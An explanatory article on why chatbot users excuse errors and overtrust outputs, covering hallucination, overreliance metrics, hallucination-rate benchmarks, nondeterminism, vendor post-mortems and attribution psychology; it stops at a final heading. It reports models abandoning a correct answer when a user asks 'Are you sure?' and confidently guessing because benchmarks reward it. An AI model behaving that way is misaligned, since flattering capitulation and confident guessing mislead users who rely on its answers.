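# Trust calibration in AI chatbots: why users excuse errors instead of checking outputs

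## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

Trust calibration means matching trust in a system to how reliable that system is for the task at hand. A chatbot user's trust can stay too high even after the user notices an error. For example, a student asks a chatbot for essay sources, looks one up, and finds that the article doesn't exist. She tells a friend, "It's having a bad day," then asks for another source and pastes it into her bibliography without looking it up.

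The invented scene illustrates trust, reliance and attribution. Trust is an attitude, in this case the student's expectation that the chatbot's answers will be right or useful. Reliance is acting on an answer, as she did when she pasted in the second source. That would still have been reliance if she had doubted the source but run out of time. When she excused the error as a bad day, she gave it a cause, which psychologists call attribution. Because a bad day is temporary, the next answer looked safe to her again.

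She skipped verification, which means testing an answer against something independent of the chatbot that gave it, such as a library catalogue. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure does not count. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, warns that language models often apologise and change a correct answer when a user challenges them. In the review's example, a model gives the correct location of the Taj Mahal, then changes it to Australia when the user asks, "Are you sure?"

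The nonexistent article is a hallucination, a false or invented statement that a language model presents as fact. The word is unfortunate because it suggests a temporary mental disturbance, and a model can produce a hallucination without one. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, argues that these systems neither intend to deceive nor have the awareness to recognise a falsehood.

### Why false statements come out as fluent as true ones

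A language model learns the statistical patterns of a large body of text and produces new text that fits them. Models almost always get grammar, tone and citation layout right because these follow patterns that recur everywhere, but a particular person's birthday follows no pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if known. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. All three answers were well-formed dates, and a reader who did not know Kalai could not have told any of them from the correct one.

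The paper shows that such errors would arise even if every sentence in the training text were true. Its argument relates generating text to using the model's own probabilities to sort statements, half of them valid and half of them errors. The share of the model's generated text that is wrong will be at least about twice the share of statements it missorts, apart from two correction terms that are small in cases like birthdays. When there is no pattern to learn, the model sorts poorly and therefore also makes errors when it generates text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had earlier shown that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model with no further training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

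Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the way benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses therefore outscores an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, so developers who optimise for the benchmarks end up rewarding confident guesses.

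### Lee and See's account

The idea of calibrated trust comes from research on autopilots and factory controls, which Lee and See (2004) brought together in *Trust in automation*. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An operator's beliefs about a machine shape this attitude, which in turn shapes their intention to rely on the machine. Whether they act on that intention also depends on their workload, time pressure and confidence in their own skill.

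People's reported trust can be a poor guide to their behavior. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to measure people's general readiness to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, more trusting people caught 53.4% of its failures and less trusting people caught 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect from their answers.

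People can trust a machine more or less than its capability warrants. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Some paper mill operators refused to use automatic controllers that would have helped them. Lee and See plot the machine's capability on the horizontal axis of a graph and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust below.

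Lee and See ask that trust not only match capability but also have resolution and specificity. Resolution means that large differences in capability should produce large differences in trust. Specificity means that trust should depend on the function in use and the moment. A person with good functional specificity might trust a chatbot to rephrase a paragraph but distrust it on page numbers. The student's excuse amounts to a claim about the moment, that the chatbot's reliability dropped today and will recover. Answers do vary from one run to the next, but a single false reference gave her no evidence that reliability had dropped.

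Their account also allows for trust that survives a visible failure. People judge automation by its performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it). Trust based on performance alone is fragile, but it can be quite stable when it rests on more than one of these. A user who believes that the chatbot works in a sensible way and exists to help can keep trusting it after a wrong answer, whether or not those beliefs are justified.

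### A worked example with 100 answers

Researchers usually measure calibration by recording which answers people accept. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user accepts 76 of the correct answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot is right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Chatbot is wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

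Underreliance is the share of right answers that the user rejects, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. Overreliance is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, here 14 out of 20, or 70%. The two rates need to be reported separately because a combined score can hide overreliance. This user made 82 good decisions out of 100 (accepting 76 right answers and rejecting 6 wrong ones), only 2 more than if they had accepted every answer.

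Knowing the chatbot's average accuracy would not help much. A second user might correctly believe that the chatbot is right 80% of the time but be unable to tell which answers are right. If this user accepts 80 out of 100 answers at random, about 64 of those will be right, and about 4 of the 20 rejected answers will be wrong. That makes 68 good decisions, compared with 80 if the user had accepted everything. The user's belief about the chatbot is perfectly calibrated, but the user still accepts 16 of the 20 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 80%. To do better, a user needs a signal that differs between right and wrong answers. Fluency is not such a signal, but Passi and colleagues note that users often treat an answer's fluency, length and speed as signs of its accuracy.

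Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested whether AI advice helps people more when its confidence labels match its accuracy. In the study, 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right on exactly 10. Each piece of advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence. The label fitted on 8 puzzles (high on right advice, low on wrong advice), was backwards on 7, and was medium on 5. The advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points where the label fitted and by 2 points where it was backwards. The researchers chose puzzles of similar difficulty, but everyone saw them in the same order with the same labels. Differences between the puzzles may therefore explain some of the 18-point gap, though it seems too large for them to explain all of it.

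Accepting an AI's advice can be sensible even when the advice turns out to be wrong. In an example that Passi and colleagues take from Fok and Weld, a person who is right 60% of the time on a task gets advice from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. The person should accept the advice, but the table grades by outcome and would count that decision as a failure on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. Grading by strategy depends instead on whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. By that standard, some of the 14 accepted errors may be forgivable. It is harder to forgive the student for accepting the second reference, because a catalogue search takes a minute and she had just seen the chatbot fail at the same task.

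A deeper weakness of the table is that chatbot use rarely fits it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists the problems. Counting agreement doesn't separate people who followed the AI from people who already held the same view. Researchers can address this by recording a first answer, then measuring how often people switch (the "switch fraction") or how far they move towards the advice (the "weight of advice"). But a conversation has no single point of decision. One answer may contain a sound argument and a false date, and a user may accept only the argument. For advice about a career or a relationship, there may be no right answer to count against. Ibrahim and colleagues would therefore also measure outcomes, such as whether the user got what they needed, and track behaviour such as clicks on sources.

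More broadly, they argue that measuring overreliance should become a central part of building language models. They answer the objection that nobody has shown the problem to be common by saying that the evidence is thin partly because valid measures are missing. This is a fair reason to measure overreliance, but it does not show how common it is.

### How often current models are wrong

The 80% in the example is an invented figure, and no real chatbot has one like it. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs a widely used test of factual questions. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes 3,000 questions that each model must answer in its own words, without web search or other tools. The company scores accuracy separately from a "hallucination rate". *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gave hallucination rates of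 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both among the strongest models available. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports 4.2% for a Google model on the same test.

The rate measures how often a model guesses instead of declining when it does not have the correct answer, not the share of its answers that are false. Suppose that two models each get 50 of 100 questions right. At a rate of 59%, the first gives wrong answers to about 30 of the other 50 and declines 20, so the user sees 80 answers, about 30 of them false. At 4.2%, the second gives about 2 wrong answers and declines 48, so the user sees 52 answers, about 2 of them false. The two models have the same accuracy, but an answer from the second deserves much more trust.

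The rate can also change a lot while the model's knowledge hardly changes. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) recorded a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor GPT-6 Astra, with accuracy up by only 4 points. The rise from 51% in September to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse, because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in between, removing questions that had become too easy and adding new ones. Because those easy questions were removed, models should make fewer errors on everyday questions than on the test.

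Chatbots fail in different ways when the task is news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. About 45% had problems, according to TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*. The journalists marked sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion as well as accuracy, so the figure covers more than false statements. It also dates from October 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models. In a newer test, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found accurate answers to many of them. The errors were concentrated in answers about policies and figures that had changed,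 and about rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom but not in the others.

That clustering is the best reason to distrust any overall rate. Shao cites a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references on scientific topics with a broad consensus, well below the rates in earlier studies. A student might check a hundred references on such a topic and find nothing wrong, then move to an obscure topic and find several invented ones. Newer versions also improve unevenly. GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points on Artificial Analysis' overall index but lost 14 on a test of questions about software, where it left out key facts more often than the previous version. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on longer tasks taken from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability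 index, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that overreliance will grow as models improve, because the fewer errors that remain sit inside more convincing text and are harder to detect. They did not measure this in users, but simple arithmetic also gives a reason to expect it, since checking finds fewer errors as accuracy rises. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time, a user who checks every answer finds an error in one of every five on average. At 99%, the same user finds one in a hundred, which at ten questions a day means an average of ten days of checking for each error found.

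## Whether a chatbot can have a bad day

The student's excuse could have been literally true, because chatbots do have bad periods. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published accounts of faults that made their chatbots' answers worse. But chance alone can also make a chatbot seem to get worse and then recover when its reliability has not changed.

### How chance looks like recovery

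A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. If the model gives the right year a probability of 70% and a wrong year 30%, it will write the wrong year in about three out of ten conversations on any day.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, and each user asks it twice, in separate conversations. In 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of cases, the first answer will be wrong and the second right, which looks like a recovery even though the model hasn't changed. Of the users who get a wrong answer first, 70% will see this apparent recovery. If the model were right 95% of the time, 95% of them would, so the better the model is at a question, the more its errors look like temporary lapses.

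Chance can also produce what looks like a bad day. If a user asks ten questions a day and each answer has a 70% chance of being right, the chatbot will get five or fewer right on about 15% of days, or roughly once a week.

These sums assume that the chatbot has the same 70% chance of getting each question right. A chatbot could also average 70% by always getting the same seven questions in ten right and always failing the other three, in which case asking again would never help. Real chatbots fall somewhere in between. When two answers conflict, the user learns that at least one is wrong, but needs an outside source to find out which.

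### Server load, long conversations and changed models

Developers can switch off the random draw by setting a value called temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token, but the answers still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this mainly to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

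The company asked one model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct. With software that kept the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

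Rounding can matter more when a model reasons at length before it answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that tiny early differences can grow into different chains of reasoning and affect accuracy. But a rounding difference could correct a wrong answer as easily as spoil a right one, so it is no reason to expect worse answers when the servers are busy.

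Two studies have tested directly whether a model's performance changes over time. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance and Its Implications* (2026) describes repeated tests of one model on a physics task. The model's accuracy averaged 63% and showed no long-term drift, but it varied with the hour and the day of the week. This comes closest to evidence of literal bad days, though it covers only one model and one task, and the researchers judged the combined pattern of hours and weekdays by eye. In *Agents of Discovery* (2025), researchers ran GPT-4.1 on a machine-learning task over five days. Responses came faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the service. The average results stayed fairly stable, but five days is too short to rule out a weekly pattern.

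There is better evidence that long conversations cause temporary trouble. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, nears that limit, the software has the model summarise the conversation and continue from the summary. Tibo (2025) reported for the Codex team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that performance fell as the number of these summaries in a session rose. OpenAI added a warning that advises users to start new conversations. Doing so fixes this problem immediately, whereas returning to the same conversation the next morning would not help.

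A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes an update to GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 6 August, while Codex kept the July version. People using "GPT-5.6 Sol" that week could therefore have been using either of two models. Some users also suspect unannounced changes. *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes shallow, almost instant answers and cites reports that ChatGPT was passing requests to a smaller model, though the poster had no way to verify this. Such a switch could affect accuracy. According to ndurner, in *GPT 5.6 release*, Sol hallucinated less than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, while the smaller Terra and Luna did worse.

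### When quality really fell

The best evidence that chatbots can have bad periods comes from post-mortems, the reports that engineers write after a failure. The table lists the faults described in two Anthropic post-mortems, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026). Sonnet, Opus and Haiku are Claude models, and Claude Code is Anthropic's coding tool.

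| What went wrong | When | Where | Published extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Stray characters appeared in answers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | No share given |
| The most probable token sometimes dropped out | From 25 August 2025; fixes on 4 and 12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | No share given |
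| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Claude Code | No share given |
| Earlier reasoning vanished on every turn | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Claude Code sessions left idle for over an hour | No share given |
| New word limits hurt coding | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Claude Code | 3% drop on one test |

The 2025 faults were in the infrastructure that runs the models. The first sent some requests to servers set up for a longer context window. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made this much more common on 29 August, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The fault was rare for customers who reached Claude through Amazon or Google, peaking at 0.18% and less than 0.0004% of requests, respectively. The second fault put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. With the third, the same prompt could work on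 one request and fail on the next.

Users had noticed the decline. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) reports "dumber edits, lost context, contradictions" in Claude Code. Users were right that something had broken, but nobody could have identified three separate faults from such symptoms. Anthropic itself struggled to diagnose them. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them to that day's traffic change.

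In 2026 the faults were in the software around the models, and the complaints matched the causes more closely. Users called Claude Code forgetful and repetitive, and a bug had been deleting the model's record of why it had taken earlier steps. Others found it less intelligent after Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. The three changes behind the complaints reached different users at different times, so symptoms varied widely with when people used the tool and which features they relied on, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026). Developers who called the same models directly saw no decline.

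At first Anthropic could not tell the reports from normal variation in user feedback. Some users felt "gaslit" by its response, according to Fortune (2026). Many also suspected the company of weakening its models to save computing power. Anthropic denied in 2025 that it ever lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load, but outsiders cannot check this. But it did change the default reasoning deliberately, accepting slightly weaker results for shorter waits. It announced the change inside the product and later called it a mistake.

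Complaints about Codex in autumn 2025 had a less clear outcome. On the OpenAI forum, users in the thread *Codex is rapidly degrading* reported poor work, and also freezes that one of them thought might be an outage. After a week of full-time investigation, Tibo reported no single large cause. The team found slightly worse results on some older hardware, which it removed, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. In January 2026, *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer johnzfitch, traced a fault in the Codex program that the team had missed to a release of 1 October, a month before OpenAI published its findings. So a developer's failure to find a cause does not prove that users imagined the problem.

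Shorter episodes have followed. Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that OpenAI's head of Codex acknowledged in May 2026 that two bugs had degraded GPT-5.5 in Codex for 48 hours. Companies' public status pages can mislead someone checking whether answers have become less accurate. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) records an error rate of around 10% for about two hours in June, but "errors" there means failed requests, not false statements. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), from 27 October, opened with a notice of a "potential issue" and gave no cause.

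Even during a real fault, most wrong answers may have nothing to do with it. Anthropic's 16% is the share of requests sent to the wrong servers in the worst hour, and the company did not publish how many of those produced errors. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally got 10% of answers wrong, and 30% when requests were misrouted. In that hour, every 100 requests would have produced about 13 wrong answers, 8 of them from correctly routed requests. In mid-August, when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, about 98% of wrong answers would have come from correctly routed requests. A user who blamed the fault for a wrong answer that month would probably have been mistaken, even though the fault was real.

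### What is still wrong tomorrow

A chatbot's model learns during training, and using it does not add to what it has learned. A fact missing on Tuesday will still be missing on Wednesday unless the developer releases a new version, the chatbot can look the fact up on the web, or the user supplies it. The tendency to guess instead of answering "I don't know" also comes from training, so it too lasts until a new version is released.

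Sampling can hide the fact that a model lacks the right answer, because its response can change each time it is asked. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. A user who asks again and gets a new answer may think the chatbot has corrected itself when it has only guessed again.

### Errors that cluster by time or by topic

A service fault makes errors cluster in time, so answers get worse on many subjects at once and improve after a repair. A knowledge gap makes errors cluster by topic, so the chatbot does badly on one subject day after day while doing well on others. Suppose a user checks 50 answers on each of two subjects on each of two days. The invented figures below show how many answers might be wrong.

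| | Fault on Tuesday | Gap in local history |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, Tuesday | 15 | 3 |
| Chemistry, Wednesday | 3 | 3 |
| Local history, Tuesday | 16 | 15 |
| Local history, Wednesday | 4 | 16 |

The user needs to ask about the same subjects on both days. Someone who asks only about chemistry on Monday and only about local history on Tuesday will see worse answers on Tuesday even if the service is working normally. The user can keep a short list of questions on several subjects, with answers already checked against a reliable source, and ask them in new conversations whenever the chatbot seems to be failing. Using new conversations rules out a cluttered history as the cause.

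A short list of questions can reveal only a severe fault. A chatbot that normally gets 90% of the questions right will still score eight or lower out of ten on about a quarter of normal days. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, a user would need about 200 questions on each day. The test can also miss a fault that depends on how people use the chatbot. The Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so asking the questions in new conversations would not have revealed it.

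With one error and no list, the student with the invented article could not have known whether a gap or a fault had caused it, but either was a reason to look up the second reference. A gap could affect that reference too, because she was asking about the same topic. If the chatbot really was having a bad day, she had more reason than usual to check, because she was asking within minutes of the first failure, and in the 2025 misrouting a follow-up message was likely to go to the same wrong server.

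## Why an excuse can keep trust intact

The student's excuse made her feel safe enough not to look up the second reference. Attribution theory, which deals with how people explain events, suggests that this is because people base their expectations on whether they think the cause of the last failure will persist.

### Weiner's three properties of a cause

According to the psychologist Weiner (2018), people look for causes mainly when an outcome is bad and unexpected, so a driver whose car starts does not ask why. The causes people settle on differ in three main ways: locus (whether the cause lies inside or outside the person who acted), stability (whether it lasts) and controllability (whether anyone could have changed it). If a student fails an exam for lack of aptitude, the cause is internal, stable and uncontrollable. If the student fails because of bad luck, the cause is external, unstable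 and also uncontrollable.

The stability of a cause governs what people expect next time. In Weiner's example, someone turned down for a date because the other person has married can expect the same answer next month, but someone turned down because the other person has the flu can still hope. People who lose a coin toss hardly change their estimate of winning the next one, while people who fail at a task of skill expect to do worse at similar tasks. The psychologist Julian Rotter had attributed this difference to locus, since skill is internal and luck external. Weiner replies that skill is also stable and luck unstable, and that stability is what changes expectations. However, in one classroom study, students' expectations followed locus and controllability more closely than stability.

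The table sorts four common excuses for a chatbot's error by these properties.

| Excuse | Where the cause lies | Does it last? | Who could change it? | What the user expects next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's having a bad day" | Chatbot | No | Nobody in the conversation | Better answers soon |
| "My prompt was poor" | User | No | The user | A better answer to a better prompt |
| "Everyone makes mistakes" | Chatbot, like anyone else | Yes | Nobody | An occasional error, as before |
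| "It's fine for this kind of task" | The kind of task | Yes | The user, by choosing tasks | Errors elsewhere, few here |

A user who blames a chatbot's error on a bad day is treating the cause like the flu, as something temporary and outside the chatbot's control. This excuse also gives the user little reason to be angry. Weiner finds that people get angry at a failure caused by low effort but sympathise when the cause was beyond anyone's control.

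Blaming the prompt gives users something to fix, and the excuse is sometimes correct. How much hope it gives depends on whether they see the cause as temporary or lasting, and people can disagree about that. A user who thinks "I worded that badly" has reason to expect a better result next time, unlike one who thinks "I'm no good at prompting." A reworded question may also get a right answer by chance, which can make the excuse seem correct even if the new wording made no difference.

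The excuse "everyone makes mistakes" doesn't fit the theory well. Fallibility is a stable cause, so it should lower expectations, yet people use the excuse to justify relying on the chatbot as before. It probably works by making the error unsurprising, since a user who already expected one wrong answer in ten learns little from seeing one. This reasoning is sound as long as the user keeps track of how often the chatbot is wrong, but a user who doesn't can make the same excuse when three answers in ten are wrong.

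The task excuse depends on how widely a cause applies, which is not among Weiner's three properties. Weiner argues that researchers have found no other property consistently across situations. But breadth matters a great deal for calibration, and it is close to what Lee and See call specificity. A user who thinks "it's fine for this" is guessing unless they have checked the chatbot's answers on this kind of task.

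Two experiments show how people explain chatbot errors when researchers ask them. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people scripted conversations in which a user called Alice catches a chatbot in an error. In one, Alice looks up an article the chatbot cited and finds it does not exist. Participants accepted that AI has limits in about 20% of their comments, expressed distrust in 18% and blamed the user's input in 4%. When the error was a wrong reservation time, which might have come from a time zone mix-up, they blamed the input in 12% of comments. One participant said they would probably stop using the chatbot after the invented article "because I would expect it to make a mistake again", which attributes the error to a stable cause.

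Another 14% of the comments on the invented article said that AI can improve. This implies that the cause of the error is temporary, though it may last until a new version is released. None of the published categories describes a passing lapse, such as a bad day. That is weak evidence that people rarely explain errors this way, since the participants were judging someone else's conversation and had no work of their own at stake.

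Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people chat with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Then a web page, an "expert" chatbot or Drew itself corrected the claim. All three corrections reduced belief in it about equally. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when Drew made the correction, compared with 4.79 when the expert did and 4.76 when the web page did. Some participants described the original claim as a good-faith mistake.

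Sen and Lee use attribution theory to explain this, arguing that the correction leads people to blame the error on incomplete information rather than incompetence. But they did not measure how stable people thought the cause was, and they measured trust only at the end, so it may have fallen in all three groups. Incomplete information is also a poor reason to expect a chatbot to do better next time, because the model usually won't have gained the missing fact.

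### What writing off errors does to an estimate

Suppose a user has seen a chatbot give 18 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and estimates that it is 90% reliable. The chatbot then gets only 5 of 10 harder tasks right. Counting every answer, it has been right 23 times out of 30, or 77%. But if the user blames four of the new errors on bad days and poor prompts and leaves them out, the count becomes 23 out of 26, or 88.5%, which is less than two points below the original estimate.

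Users can be justified in ignoring some of a chatbot's answers when they judge its reliability. If a fault spoiled one day's answers and the developer has repaired it, those answers are weak evidence of how the chatbot will perform next week. But the user should then ignore that day's right answers too. Ignoring only the errors creates a bias that more experience will not remove. If a chatbot is right half the time and a user excuses four in every five errors, the user will eventually estimate its reliability at 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%.

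The full count can also mislead. If the next task is harder, the score of 5 out of 10 on harder tasks is more relevant than the 23 out of 30 overall, although ten answers are too few for a precise estimate. A user who counts every answer makes no excuses but still expects too much, because 20 of the 30 answers came from easier tasks.

### Why people might choose a passing cause

Weiner's theory describes what follows once a person has settled on a cause. It does not explain why anyone would say that software is having a bad day, as if it were a person. The reason may be habit, since Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued in 2000 that people apply social rules to computers without thinking. *Forgiveness in human-machine interaction* (2025) summarises their work as showing that people return favours to computers and treat them as teammates, while maintaining that nobody should treat a computer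 as human. Someone who makes allowances for a tired colleague might do the same for a chatbot.

This account does not require users to believe that the chatbot has moods, and few seem to. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked participants about human qualities in AI, about 66% of the comments described it as lacking them and 3% as having them. *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth* (Bhat and Long, 2025) describes the same gap between knowledge and feeling, citing middle-school pupils who found ChatGPT "supportive" while knowing it was artificial.

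Bhat and Long also audited six chatbots and listed features that encourage users to respond socially, including a warm tone and text that appears gradually, as if someone were typing. They did not test how these features affect users. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, so the delay partly reflects how the text is generated, though Bhat and Long regard the gradual text as a design choice that imitates thought.

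Social habits alone cannot explain why users forgive a chatbot's errors, because people also apply social rules when they blame each other. A colleague who invented a source, for example, might get no sympathy.

Theories of anthropomorphism say more about when people see human traits in things. In *On seeing human* (2007), Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo name three factors:

- how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to apply
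- the motive to explain and predict what something does
- the desire for company

A chatbot's fluent language could lead users to compare it to a person, and an unexplained error could make them want an explanation. On the need for company, Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* describes a study in which lonelier people were more likely to see human traits in Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that rolls away from its owner.

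The need for an explanation is most relevant to errors. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (Waytz, 2010) gives the example of a car, which seems mindless while it responds predictably but seems to have a mind of its own when it stalls. People also explain actions by mental states more often when their attention is stretched, as it might be for a student near a deadline. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) reports that the more often people's computers malfunctioned, the more they thought of them as having minds. That is only a correlation, but experiments support it. In three experiments, participants attributed more mental states to gadgets and robots that behaved unpredictably. In another, people who were paid to predict a robot's behaviour saw it as more human.

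Describing something in human terms can also make people feel that they understand it. In one of Waytz's experiments, participants chose from a set that included a puppy, a robot and an alarm clock, and wrote about two things as if they were human and two others objectively. They felt better able to understand and predict the ones they had described as human. Waytz leaves open whether they really could. Excusing a chatbot's error as a bad day might likewise make the user feel they have explained it, so they stop looking for the cause. None of the experiments Waytz describes tested this with chatbots.

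Human terms do not always suggest a temporary cause, though. A user could also call the chatbot a liar, which implies a lasting trait. Waytz cites research in which describing the stock market in human terms led people to expect its trends to continue. Anthropomorphism may therefore explain why users excuse a chatbot in human terms, but not why their excuses suggest the error is temporary.

Some evidence links seeing a mind in a machine to what people think caused its failure. In *When robots appear to have a mind*, van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019) found that observers saw more agency in a robot when its failure seemed to come from lack of effort than when it seemed to come from lack of ability. Effort can change from one attempt to the next, so when a failure looks like laziness, people may both explain it in human terms and hope the robot will improve. Human-like features can also reduce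 blame directly. In a driving simulator study described by Chicago Booth, people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a woman's name and voice, and they blamed it less after an accident that the researchers had programmed.

Cognitive dissonance gives users a motive to choose the hopeful explanation. Leon Festinger proposed in the 1950s that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they do, and that they ease the discomfort by changing whatever is easiest to change. A student who keeps using a chatbot to find sources, despite knowing that it invents sources, could stop using it or start checking, but it takes less effort to decide that the last error does not count.

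There is little direct evidence for this. *Forgiveness in human-machine interaction* reports on focus groups with 27 young adults, who talked mostly about phones, computers and apps. Some who depended on a technology for work felt they had "no choice but to forgive" it. That fits dissonance, but people with no alternative also have a practical reason to keep using a technology, whether or not they feel discomfort.

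Another finding from the same groups goes against dissonance. People were less forgiving when they had spent more money on a device or more effort repairing it, whereas dissonance theory usually predicts that people will defend what they have invested heavily in. A better test would give two groups the same chatbot error, let only one group stop using the chatbot, and compare their explanations. If dissonance is involved, people who freely chose to continue should make more excuses, because those who had to continue could blame the researchers.

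### The expectation that machines are consistent

People also tend to think of machines as consistent. If a calculator gets one sum wrong, its owner will probably throw it away, because whatever caused the error will presumably cause it again. By this reasoning, a single error should damage trust in a chatbot more than trust in a person, whose mistake may be due to a passing mood.

In a 2020 paper, *Robots or frontline employees?*, Belanche, Casaló and colleagues tested whether people expect machines' failures to recur. They asked 331 Americans to imagine being served at a hotel reception by a robot or a human, then to rate from 1 to 7 how likely a similar situation was to happen there again. After good service, the average was 6.38 for both. After a failure, it was 6.21 for the robot and 5.68 for the human. People expected good service to continue from either, but thought the human's failure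 was less likely to recur than the robot's.

A second experiment, with 229 people, used imaginary restaurant encounters to compare two descriptions of the same robot waiter. People rated the likelihood that a failure would recur at 6.25 for the robot described as repeating fixed routines, 5.94 for the one described as learning from experience, and 5.43 for a human. The differences were modest, and even the human's failure seemed likely to recur. But the results suggest that people give a machine more benefit of the doubt when they think it learns. Users who believe that a chatbot learns from their corrections may do the same, even though its model does not learn from them.

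Some people abandon algorithms after seeing them fail, a response known as algorithm aversion. People who firmly believed that chatbots were consistent would likewise drop one after its first serious error. But users get mixed signals about consistency, because chatbots are machines that talk like people and visibly change their answers. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) argues that theories of trust in older automation explain only some of how people respond to chatbots, in part because systems with a memory adapt to each user.

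People are more careful when a chatbot's explanations are inconsistent. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants answered questions with help from a chatbot called Theta. They relied less on its explanations when these were inconsistent, even if its answer was correct. They also asked follow-up questions 43% of the time, compared with 22% for consistent explanations, and spent about 77 seconds on a question instead of 57. But the extra effort didn't make them better at spotting wrong answers. When Theta was wrong, they got about 45% of the questions right whether or not its explanations were consistent.

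### When skipping a check is reasonable

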